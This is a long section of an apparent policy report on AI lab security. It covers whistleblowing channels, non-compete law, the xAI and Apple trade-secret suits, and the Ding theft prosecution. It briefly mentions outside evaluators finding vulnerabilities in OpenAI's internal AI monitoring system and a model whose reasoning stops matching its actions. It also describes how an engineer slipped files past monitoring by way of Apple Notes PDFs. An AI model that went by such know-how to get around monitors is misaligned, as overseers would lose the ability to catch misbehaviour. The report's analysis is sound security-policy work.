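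The public evidence is therefore too thin to show who is right, and it includes no allegation that the three took model weights. It does show a fairly clear gap between OpenAI's rules and its researchers' work with outside safety groups. The researchers say that OpenAI was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along, and they ask it to write down how staff may work with these groups. An employee who makes a mistake in dealing with METR has no legal protection, because METR is neither a government official nor a lawyer, and SB 53 does not protect reports to it.

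The contacts were also useful. In a three-week pilot in July and August, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, which METR had not checked. Access was still limited. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the audit of the Hugging Face incident and allowed data on only one week of it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that nobody outside the labs yet has a say in how much of a safety incident becomes public.

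At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

### How secrecy discourages warnings

Controls on copying weights do very little to suppress warnings, because employees can describe a danger without a copy of the weights, and a report of a few pages is too small for an egress limit to slow down. Controls on sharing methods can suppress warnings more, because evidence that a model is dangerous is often mixed with details of how the company built it.

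Compartmentalising information makes some dangers harder to notice. If only one team knows that a new training technique makes a model's reasoning unreadable, and only another team knows that the company relies on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, both may miss the problem.

Tighter access controls make it harder to report anonymously. If 2,000 people can open a document that later reaches a regulator, there are 2,000 suspects. If only 20 people have access, investigators can interview all of them in a couple of days and may already know which two had complained. The individually marked copies that RAND recommends at its fourth security level can narrow the list to one person. An anonymous hotline offers little protection to an employee if nobody else could have known the information reported.

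Leak investigations also tend to find the people with the most outside contacts, including lab staff who work with evaluators, whether or not they leaked anything. The three researchers argue that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they are not neutral, and the 394 signatures date from before the dismissals. A fall in the number of OpenAI staff willing to sign the next letter would be better evidence. Meanwhile, the companies are investing more in such investigations. According to figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, cited by Huxiu, hiring for insider-threat work rose from 14 posts in 2025 to 33 in 2026 at Anthropic, and from 9 to 22 at OpenAI.

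### Keeping compartments and a reporting channel

US intelligence agencies have for decades combined secrecy with a way for employees to report concerns. Under a 1998 law, an employee with an "urgent concern" about classified work can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. This lets employees report outside their own chain of command while keeping the information among people with clearance. The original law did not forbid retaliation, which Congress and the White House addressed only later.

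An AI company could appoint two or three people who answer to the board and may enter any compartment to look into a concern. Their knowledge would make them attractive targets for spies, so they should start with a description of the danger and ask for the method only if they need it. For example, "Since the last training change, the model's written reasoning no longer matches what it does" is enough to start an inquiry without revealing the change. RAND's second insight level asks companies to protect staff who report security concerns, and a company could extend the same protection to staff who report concerns about the models.

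The security team should not be able to read this channel. If the software that looks for unusual behaviour also flags visits to the reporting page, few people will use the channel.

Work with outside evaluators needs written rules on which subjects staff may discuss, which app they may use, and who can approve exceptions. An approved app that keeps its messages would be less private than Signal, but it would have given both Korbak and OpenAI a record of whether he followed the rules.

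Finally, someone outside the security team, such as a board committee, could review any plan to fire a person who has recently reported a concern or who works with evaluators, and give the reasons in writing. The review would not make the weights less safe, because the company can suspend a suspected spy's access within minutes and then take two weeks to decide on the dismissal.

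## Hiring from rival labs: non-compete law and the xAI and Apple lawsuits

Most people who leave an AI lab have no quarrel with it and are taking another job, often with a competitor. Whether the old employer can make them wait before starting depends mainly on where they work. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI research, usually doesn't let employers do this.

### California's ban on non-competes

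California law voids nearly every contract that stops someone from working in a lawful trade or profession. The rule dates from 1872, and its main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court rejected even narrow non-competes for employees, and since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts signed in other states.

Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Stanford and Columbia, argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's old rule against enforcing non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian had compared the two regions in 1994 and credited Silicon Valley's culture of job-hopping and open conversation. Gilson thought the culture followed from the law. Massachusetts courts enforced non-competes, so an engineer who left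 a company there might have to wait a year or two before joining a competitor, and by then the engineer's knowledge would be out of date. An engineer in California could join a competitor immediately.

Gilson describes a collective action problem. Each company wants to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's, but if every company enforces non-competes, none can hire from the others and the whole region learns more slowly. No company will drop its non-competes alone, because it would lose know-how and gain none in return. A law that voids all of them at once solves the problem. Gilson also saw a cost, since companies may spend less on developing know-how if they expect to lose it when engineers leave. He did not recommend that every state copy California.

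*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) partly supports the view that California's non-compete law encourages people to change jobs. College-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. They moved about as often in other Californian clusters, which suggests that state law mattered more than local culture. Outside the computer industry, though, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, so the law seems to increase movement only in some industries.

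### Michigan's accidental experiment

California differs from other states in so many ways that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of its non-compete law. Michigan offers a cleaner test because it changed its law by mistake. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but a new antitrust statute in 1985 repealed the ban along with other older laws. The legislature's analyses of the bill did not mention non-competes. Employers could now enforce them, although nobody had lobbied for the change or expected it.

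Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming studied the episode in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). They followed inventors through US patent records and counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. To remove national trends, they compared the change in how often Michigan inventors moved after 1985 with the change over the same years in states that still did not enforce non-competes. They also allowed for upheavals in the car industry. Michigan inventors became about 8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. The drop was roughly twice as large for inventors whose skills were specific to one company or who worked in a narrow technical field.

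AI researchers at frontier labs probably resemble that second group, since only a handful of companies can use someone who knows how to run a very large training job. But the patent records miss inventors who never patent their work, and AI labs keep many of their best methods secret.

Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015) that after Michigan began enforcing non-competes, inventors became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce them, and the most productive inventors were especially likely to go. A country that lets its labs stop researchers from joining rivals may therefore lose some of them to a country that doesn't.

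Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut traced semiconductor patents in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999) and found that ideas spread locally where engineers moved between local firms, as they did in Silicon Valley. Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson found in *Noncompete Covenants* (2011) that extra venture capital produced more patents, new companies and jobs in states that restricted non-competes than in states that enforced them.

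The broadest study is *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023), which covers every change in state law from 1991 to 2014. An average-sized increase in enforcement cut patenting by 16 to 19 percent over the following ten years. Jessica Jeffers found evidence for Gilson's worry in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024). Stricter enforcement led established companies in knowledge-intensive industries to invest more, but fewer people started new companies.

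Banning non-competes benefits workers. Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that these workers' job mobility rose by 11 percent afterward and the pay of new hires by 4 percent.

The evidence is fairly consistent that non-competes reduce job mobility, and most of it suggests that they also slow innovation. But these studies count a new patent or a new company as a gain. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up would see a rule that cut the spread of training methods by a sixth as a benefit. Economic research can show how much know-how moves, but deciding whether that movement belongs under B or M in the simple account of a move requires a judgment about AI.

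### Paid notice in Britain and the failed federal ban

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of the company's British staff, including some who worked on its Gemini models, had six-month non-competes, and that some senior researchers had year-long ones. The company paid them during these periods. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly that people there contacted him every week in despair, asking how to get out. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively.

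Pay removes the worst hardship, but a year is a long time in AI. A non-compete bars a person only from working for rivals, so a researcher could still join a university or the UK AI Security Institute. A person serving a long notice period, which employers often call garden leave, remains an employee and generally needs the company's permission to take any other job, including one with the government. Long notice periods therefore also delay the moves that carry the least commercial risk.

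Britain's previous government proposed a three-month cap on non-competes in 2023 and did not legislate for it before losing office the next year.

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, voted 3–2 for a rule banning nearly all non-competes. It estimated that about 30 million American workers had signed one. In August, two weeks before the rule was due to take effect, a federal judge in Texas struck it down nationwide, ruling that the commission had no authority to make it. The commission, under new leadership, abandoned its appeal in September 2025 and went back to challenging individual employers.

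The rule would have changed less for AI than its scale suggests. It could have added little to Californian law, and it allowed garden leave if the person stayed employed at full pay.

### Skill, memory and stolen files

A company that can't enforce a non-compete has to rely on trade secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a secret sue someone who takes it by improper means, such as theft or breaking a promise of confidentiality. The owner can also sue a company that acquires the secret with reason to know it was taken improperly, or that uses it without consent.

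Courts treat general skill, knowledge and experience as the worker's own. An engineer who has learned to tell from a few graphs why a training run is failing can use that ability at any employer, but the exact mix of data in an unreleased model is a secret. Much of what researchers know falls between the two, such as a strong suspicion that some popular technique stops working in very large models. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most US states have adopted, extends protection to knowledge of what does not work, but a company would have to show that the researcher took a specific finding and not just good judgment.

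A trade secret is still protected when a departing employee takes it only in memory. The supreme courts of Washington, in 1999, and Ohio, in 2008, both ruled against former employees who had memorized customer information. In principle, a remembered training recipe has the same protection as a copied one, but its theft is much harder to prove because memorizing it leaves no trace for an expert to examine.

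Some employers have tried to get around the problem by arguing that disclosure is inevitable. Their best-known victory is a 1995 appeal ruling against William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for sports drinks and had taken a job at its competitor Quaker. Although nobody showed that he had taken documents, the court kept him out of the new job for about five months, reasoning that he could hardly make decisions there without drawing on what he knew.

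California's courts rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a judge bar someone from a job because of what they know, in 2002. The doctrine gives the employer a non-compete that the employee never agreed to, and it is most likely to restrict the people who know the most. The Defend Trade Secrets Act similarly prohibits courts from using it to stop a person from taking a job, and requires any conditions on the job to rest on evidence of a threatened theft, "not merely on the information the person knows".

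So in California an AI company has a remedy against files and very little against memory.

### xAI against Xuechen Li

In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had joined in February 2024 straight from a doctorate at Stanford. According to the complaint, quoted in Keegan's *Musk’s xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets*, he sold about $7 million of xAI shares back to the company and copied confidential files on 25 July 2025, the day he completed the second sale. He resigned three days later and had a job lined up at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI also says that Li admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide what he had done.

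If the allegations are accurate, Li fits the pattern in the Carnegie Mellon cases, where the last theft usually happened within weeks of departure. He allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned, so a company that began monitoring him only that day would have had to check earlier logs to find the copying.

In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered Li to hand over his personal devices and cloud accounts for examination, according to 21CTO's *Why Is xAI Blocking Its Ex‑Engineer From Joining OpenAI?* The order also barred him from AI work at OpenAI until investigators confirmed that they had recovered and deleted the material.

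Although it may resemble a non-compete, the order rested on xAI's allegation of specific copying, and the restriction was to end once the files were back under control. It addressed the risk from files (p × F in the simple account) and left Li free to use his general skill afterwards. OpenAI says he never worked there. The separate case against OpenAI did not decide whether Li stole anything, so xAI's claims about him remain allegations.

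### xAI against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI around the same time, nearly all for OpenAI, and xAI claimed OpenAI was hiring them to get xAI's secrets. xAI accused two of the eight, including Li, of copying source code.

Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal, or that the new hires used stolen material once they arrived, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft*. She gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. When xAI asked for six months, she refused because a company should investigate before it sues. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

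raed.co's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the second version of xAI's complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, that Li understood both, and that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4.

On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without letting xAI amend it. She wrote that asking candidates about their past projects is a routine part of hiring, and that ruling otherwise could expose employers to a lawsuit whenever they asked (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). Before the hearing she had warned that xAI's theory came close to "imposing liability based on mere possession" (Law360, *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*).

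Suppose an engineer keeps a file of stolen code on a personal laptop, joins a new company and never opens the file again. The engineer may well be liable, but the new company has neither received the secret nor used it. The company would be far more exposed to liability if it looked the other way while the engineer pasted the code into its repository.

xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July. OpenAI has asked for its legal fees.

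Even if its complaint had survived, xAI would have had trouble proving that OpenAI used what it allegedly received. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises this problem. A search of the repository might find copied source code. Use of a training method is harder to prove, because the method's effect is spread across billions of numbers in the finished model, and a rival could have found the same method independently. The best evidence would probably be ordinary records from the time, such as a log showing that an experiment suddenly started with the right settings a week after a new colleague arrived.

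That difficulty weakens the deterrent against the kind of theft AI labs have most reason to fear. It also protects honest companies, which would otherwise have to prove where every idea came from.

### Apple against OpenAI

Apple's case concerns consumer devices, not AI models, but it describes in much more detail how departing staff might take secrets with them. OpenAI is building its own hardware and has hired about 400 people from Apple. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its subsidiary io Products and two former employees: Chang Liu, an engineer, and Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

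Apple says Liu left in January with a company laptop he never returned. While working for OpenAI, he allegedly discovered that a software bug still gave him access to Apple's file servers, and allegedly downloaded presentations, hardware designs and testing procedures. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to Alyssa Peng, a friend still at Apple, according to the complaint as quoted in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026). Apple alleges that Peng kept passing him information, that he told her which confidential material to study for her own interview at OpenAI, and that he helped her copy files without alerting Apple's security team. Peng joined OpenAI in the spring, and Apple has not sued her.

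The allegations about what OpenAI knew rest mainly on Tan's conduct. Apple says that he used job interviews to ask about unreleased products, invited candidates to bring prototypes and components, and gave recruits a checklist for leaving Apple without attracting attention. One candidate was surprised that people could take such things out of the office. Forlini (2026), in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*, adds that someone at OpenAI allegedly persuaded an Apple supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique by implying that Apple had agreed. She also notes that Apple's claims about the company are much less specific than those about the two men.

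OpenAI and both men deny the accusations. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages showing that Liu's former colleagues asked him for help after he left. One of them spent more than a week copying files from Liu's personal iCloud account. Liu suggested signing out of his messages on that machine because his new employer's business might start to appear there. Colleagues sent him technical questions into March, until one of them called the conversation "highly irregular" and asked to leave it.

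These messages make Liu look less like a thief, at least in his dealings with that team, but they are not evidence against the claim that he downloaded files from Apple's servers.

OpenAI also disputes that it had any warning. Apple originally said it had written to OpenAI in February and received no reply. OpenAI says Apple's outside lawyer confused two surnames, sent the letter to the general counsel by mistake, and then thanked him for a phone call that someone else had made. It says it heard nothing more for five months. This matters legally because a clear warning would have given OpenAI reason to know that its staff might hold stolen information, making it harder to claim ignorance.

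Whichever side is right, most of the routes in this dispute were open because Apple handled a departure badly. It let a laptop go missing, left work files in a personal account, and did not cut off a former employee's access to its servers. The exit procedures at RAND's second insight level are meant to catch these lapses, and they do not require limits on where a person may work next. The alleged checklist is a more serious obstacle, because people who know how a company examines departing employees can plan around those checks.

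In October the case began to go Apple's way. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that on 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over its guides and scripts for interviewing Apple staff, along with copies of devices it had already collected. A trade secrets lawsuit can easily give a company access to more of its rival's secrets. Davila refused Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on batteries, power management and metal finishes, and he found OpenAI's complaint that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous".

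The next day Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring Apple's former employees from using its information, though he called a proposed inspection of every relevant device a "huge ask" (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). Apple now says the court has ordered OpenAI to stop using its confidential information, but such an order does not settle whether anyone stole it.

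On 27 November OpenAI countersued Apple, accusing it of rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and seen its plans for future devices. In October OpenAI had told the court that he sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It now suggests he may have joined to steal this information, which would mean he was planted by a competitor. Apple says it found no OpenAI information and denies using any.

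OpenAI's other main claim is that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, makes it hard to separate work from personal material when they leave, and keeps looking at those accounts afterwards. OpenAI calls this a "trap" that lets Apple accuse almost anyone who goes to a competitor, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). If a court accepted that argument, it would mean a company in California had found a substitute for the non-competes it cannot use. The trial is set for 19 July 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

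The xAI and Apple suits were both about a company that hired aggressively from a rival, but they have gone differently so far because of the hiring company's own conduct. xAI could point to an interview in which a candidate described his work, but interviewers normally ask about that. Apple alleges that an OpenAI executive asked candidates to bring hardware, which is not a normal interview request.

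### Would holding researchers back have helped?

Public accounts of the three lawsuits describe source code, hardware designs and product plans, but not model weights. They describe this information leaving through personal accounts, an unreturned laptop, a login that still worked, and alleged conversations in interviews.

Non-competes might have prevented some of this. The Carnegie Mellon cases suggest that people often copy files for use in their next job, so barring them from that job also removes much of the reason to copy. A non-compete can therefore lower p as well as M. It would do little to stop someone who intends to take the files to another country, as in the criminal case of a Google engineer.

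A non-compete also delays employees who have done nothing wrong. Apple says it has reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. With Liu, Tan and Peng, that makes at least 14 people out of about 400, or 3.5 percent. Apple's own lawyer told the judge that OpenAI did not have "400 bad apples". The true share could be higher, because Apple says it can see only what happened on its own devices, and a court may yet decide that it is lower. On these figures, a one-year non-compete would have held back about 386 people whom Apple has not accused in order to stop the 14 it has.

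When a researcher carries methods in memory, the value of a waiting period before they join a rival depends on how quickly the methods become outdated. At the average rate of progress described earlier, methods that halve the computing needed for a given result would save a rival about eight months. If the rival would otherwise rediscover the methods on its own at that average pace, each month the researcher waits reduces that gain by a month.

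| What the researcher's methods save | Gain to the rival with no wait | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the computing | 1 month | None | None |
| Half | 8 months | 2 months | None |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| Seven-eighths | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

The six- and twelve-month non-competes reported at Google DeepMind would therefore eliminate the advantage a rival gains from learning one or two ordinary improvements, but only reduce the advantage it gains from hiring someone who knows the whole recipe. If the rival has made different discoveries of its own, the researcher's knowledge adds to them, and the wait achieves less than the table suggests. Faster progress shortens the wait needed, since a method that goes out of date in half the time needs only half the wait.

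The case for restricting moves to rival labs is strongest for the few people who know a complete training recipe, and it depends on the view that faster progress at a rival is harmful. But a company would block a researcher who could make a competitor's model safer as readily as one who could make it more capable. It would be hard to write a non-compete that distinguished between them, because so many people work on both safety and capabilities.

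Safety staff also lose bargaining power when they can't leave. A researcher who objects to a release has some influence over the decision if they can start at another lab in two weeks, but much less if they would have to spend a year at home, cut off from current models and perhaps with outdated skills by the end. Colleagues who see this may be less willing to object themselves. The threat of a lawsuit can have a similar effect even in California, particularly when lawsuits name individual engineers and experts search their phones.

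Where the law allows it, a company could reduce the cost of paid waiting periods by limiting them to staff who know an unreleased model's full training recipe, capping them at three to six months, and releasing people at once if they are going to a government institute or an independent evaluator. The hiring lab can help by telling candidates in writing to bring no files or hardware, checking that they have returned their old employer's devices, and keeping them off the project closest to their old one for the first few months. Keeping a record of these steps would also give the hiring lab its best defence in court.

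## The Google engineer who copied AI documents

The xAI and Apple disputes are civil suits between companies, but the government can also prosecute an employee who steals trade secrets. The AI case with the fullest public record is against Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres.

### A year of uploads

Ding made his first upload on 21 May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He copied material from confidential files into Apple Notes on his Google laptop, converted the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. He continued on and off until 2 May 2023, though the charges cover only June 2022 to April 2023.

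Prosecutors told the jury that copying the material through Apple Notes got it past Google's monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). A PDF made from pasted notes is a new file without the original's name or history, so software that watches for particular documents has less to identify it by.

The known size of the theft grew during the case. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files, and the 2025 version more than 1,000. The government later put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of those documents as trade secrets.

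The charged documents fell into seven categories. Three covered Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs: the chip's internal workings, how Google builds machines from it, and the software that manages those machines. Two covered Google's systems for graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines, and its software.

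The material contained no model weights, so a thief who had all of it still couldn't run Gemini, but could learn a good deal about building a computer to train a model like it. The documents are closer to methods than to weights, although they concern the machines and not the training itself. There was far too much to memorize, so Ding needed files.

An egress limit would not have slowed him down. At 3,000 characters a page, 14,000 pages of plain text come to 42 MB, which takes 42 seconds to transfer at 1 MB per second. Diagrams would make the PDFs larger, but he had a year to copy them.

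In June 2022 the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a young Chinese AI company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

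### How Google found out

On 24 November 2023, Ding pitched his company, Zhisuan, at a Beijing investor conference run by MiraclePlus, a startup programme whose affiliate had just taken 7 percent of the company. A document he sent colleagues that week described Google's platform of 10,000 chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google first detected an upload by Ding on 2 December, when he was still in China and copied more files to a second personal account. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He then signed a statement that he had destroyed all copies of Google's non-public information, without mentioning the earlier uploads.

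Google did not search the rest of his history for another three weeks. During that time Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. He downloaded the stolen documents from the cloud to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The download therefore came after he signed the statement that he no longer had them.

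Around 29 December, Google learned of the Beijing presentation. It suspended Ding's network access, locked his laptop and searched his past activity, where it found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at Ding's office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. Prosecutors said the employee was a former intern doing him a favour. The badge records had placed Ding in the United States on the day he signed the statement.

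The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

### The trial

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he copied the documents, but argued that they were not trade secrets. The law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has value because it is secret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that Google labelled documents incoherently. One file marked confidential contained a cartoon. They also said that Google had patented, and therefore published, much of the technology, and that its value came from the billions Google had spent building it.

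Prosecutors replied that the documents would have let Ding skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. The Wire China reported that prosecutors could not show he had passed the documents to anyone.

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one of each for every category of documents. The defence's point about the money Google had spent was a poor answer to the theft charge, but it was a reasonable argument about harm. A small company can't do much with a design for linking thousands of TPUs if nobody will sell it TPUs. The GPU documents were probably more useful to Zhisuan because GPUs are sold on the open market, though US export controls limit which ones China can buy.

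### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. The maximum is ten years in prison for each count. For economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an agent or instrumentality of one. A company can be an instrumentality if a government substantially owns or controls it. The maximum is 15 years.

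The espionage charge depends on the defendant's state of mind when he steals, and a foreign government does not have to be involved in the theft. Before trial, Ding tried to have the espionage counts dismissed, arguing that no state had sponsored or coordinated his copying. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, Courthouse News reported.

The prosecution's evidence on this dated from after the charged thefts. Ding's investor slides cited Chinese national policy on AI, and he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach "the international level" in computing power. An internal memo listed state agencies and universities as possible customers. The indictment dates all of these to November and December 2023, more than six months after the thefts ended. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria also discussed evidence from September and October 2023, and called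 it a "real stretch" to infer from it what Ding intended in April 2023.

Prosecutors answered that the jury could find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start, in May 2022. They also pointed to his download in December 2023, by which time the evidence of his intentions was much stronger. But Chhabria said they had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said a few sentences at trial could have solved the problem.

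On 29 June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and refused a new trial. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he made the uploads, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Reuters reported that on 20 August he set aside the seven espionage convictions, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Less than seven months earlier, the FBI had announced Ding's conviction as the first for AI-related economic espionage.

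### What the ruling means for prosecuting theft as spying

Suppose an engineer copies designs in spring, planning to start a company, and in autumn decides to sell the company's services to a state university. On Chhabria's reasoning, the spring copying is ordinary theft. Prosecutors can prove espionage only if they show that the engineer already had something like the autumn plan in mind when copying the designs, or that the engineer stole again after forming it.

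That pattern is probably common among people who steal to found a company, because they need the technology first and approach officials later, when they want money and customers. The espionage charge fits much better when a foreign service recruited the employee before the theft, because their messages would predate it. Adams and Brown (2026) add in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can also weaken proof of intent. Chhabria called Ding's efforts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

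Prosecutors could avoid part of the problem by charging the latest act of copying as well as the earliest, and by telling the jury which evidence of intent goes with each act. The rest is harder, because almost any founder raising money in China for an AI company has reason to mention national policy, and many researchers apply to talent programmes without stealing anything. If a slide about state policy were enough to prove intent, there would be almost no distinction between a Chinese spy and a thief with a Chinese company.

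Chhabria raised a related concern in April 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Charges that treat a commercial motive as a political one could also put off some of the foreign researchers US labs depend on.

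One objection to relying on theft charges is that they understate the danger. A Chinese company that learns to build better AI supercomputers may help its government whether or not the thief intended this, and the theft offence takes no account of that help. But a court can still weigh the seriousness of the theft at sentencing, and the government has other tools, such as sanctions. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported. It used a 2023 law aimed at foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and did not need a jury to find that Ding meant to help Beijing.

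The ruling does not bind other courts. Prosecutors can appeal an acquittal that follows a guilty verdict, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Ding's sentence and Chenguang Gong's

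On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Only the written judgment can show which is right, but both figures are far below the maximum of $250,000 for each count.

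Being sentenced to one day less than a year may matter more to Ding than the fine, because US immigration law treats a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation close to automatic. He may still be deportable on other grounds.

About nine months earlier, another engineer, Chenguang Gong, had been sentenced to 46 months in prison for the same offence. Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, joined a defence contractor near Los Angeles in January 2023 to manage the design of infrared sensor chips. Between about 30 March and 26 April he moved more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to three personal storage devices, more than 1,800 of them after he had accepted a job at a competitor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, the files included blueprints for sensors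 that detect missile launches and help military aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to one count. Besides the prison term, the judge fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution.

Gong's sentence was nearly four times as long as Ding's, although Ding was convicted at trial on seven counts. The number of charges evidently mattered less than what the two men took. Gong's files had direct military uses, his employer had marked many of them as export-controlled, and prosecutors valued the secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars. But two cases can't establish a rule, and some of the gap may reflect differences between the judges.

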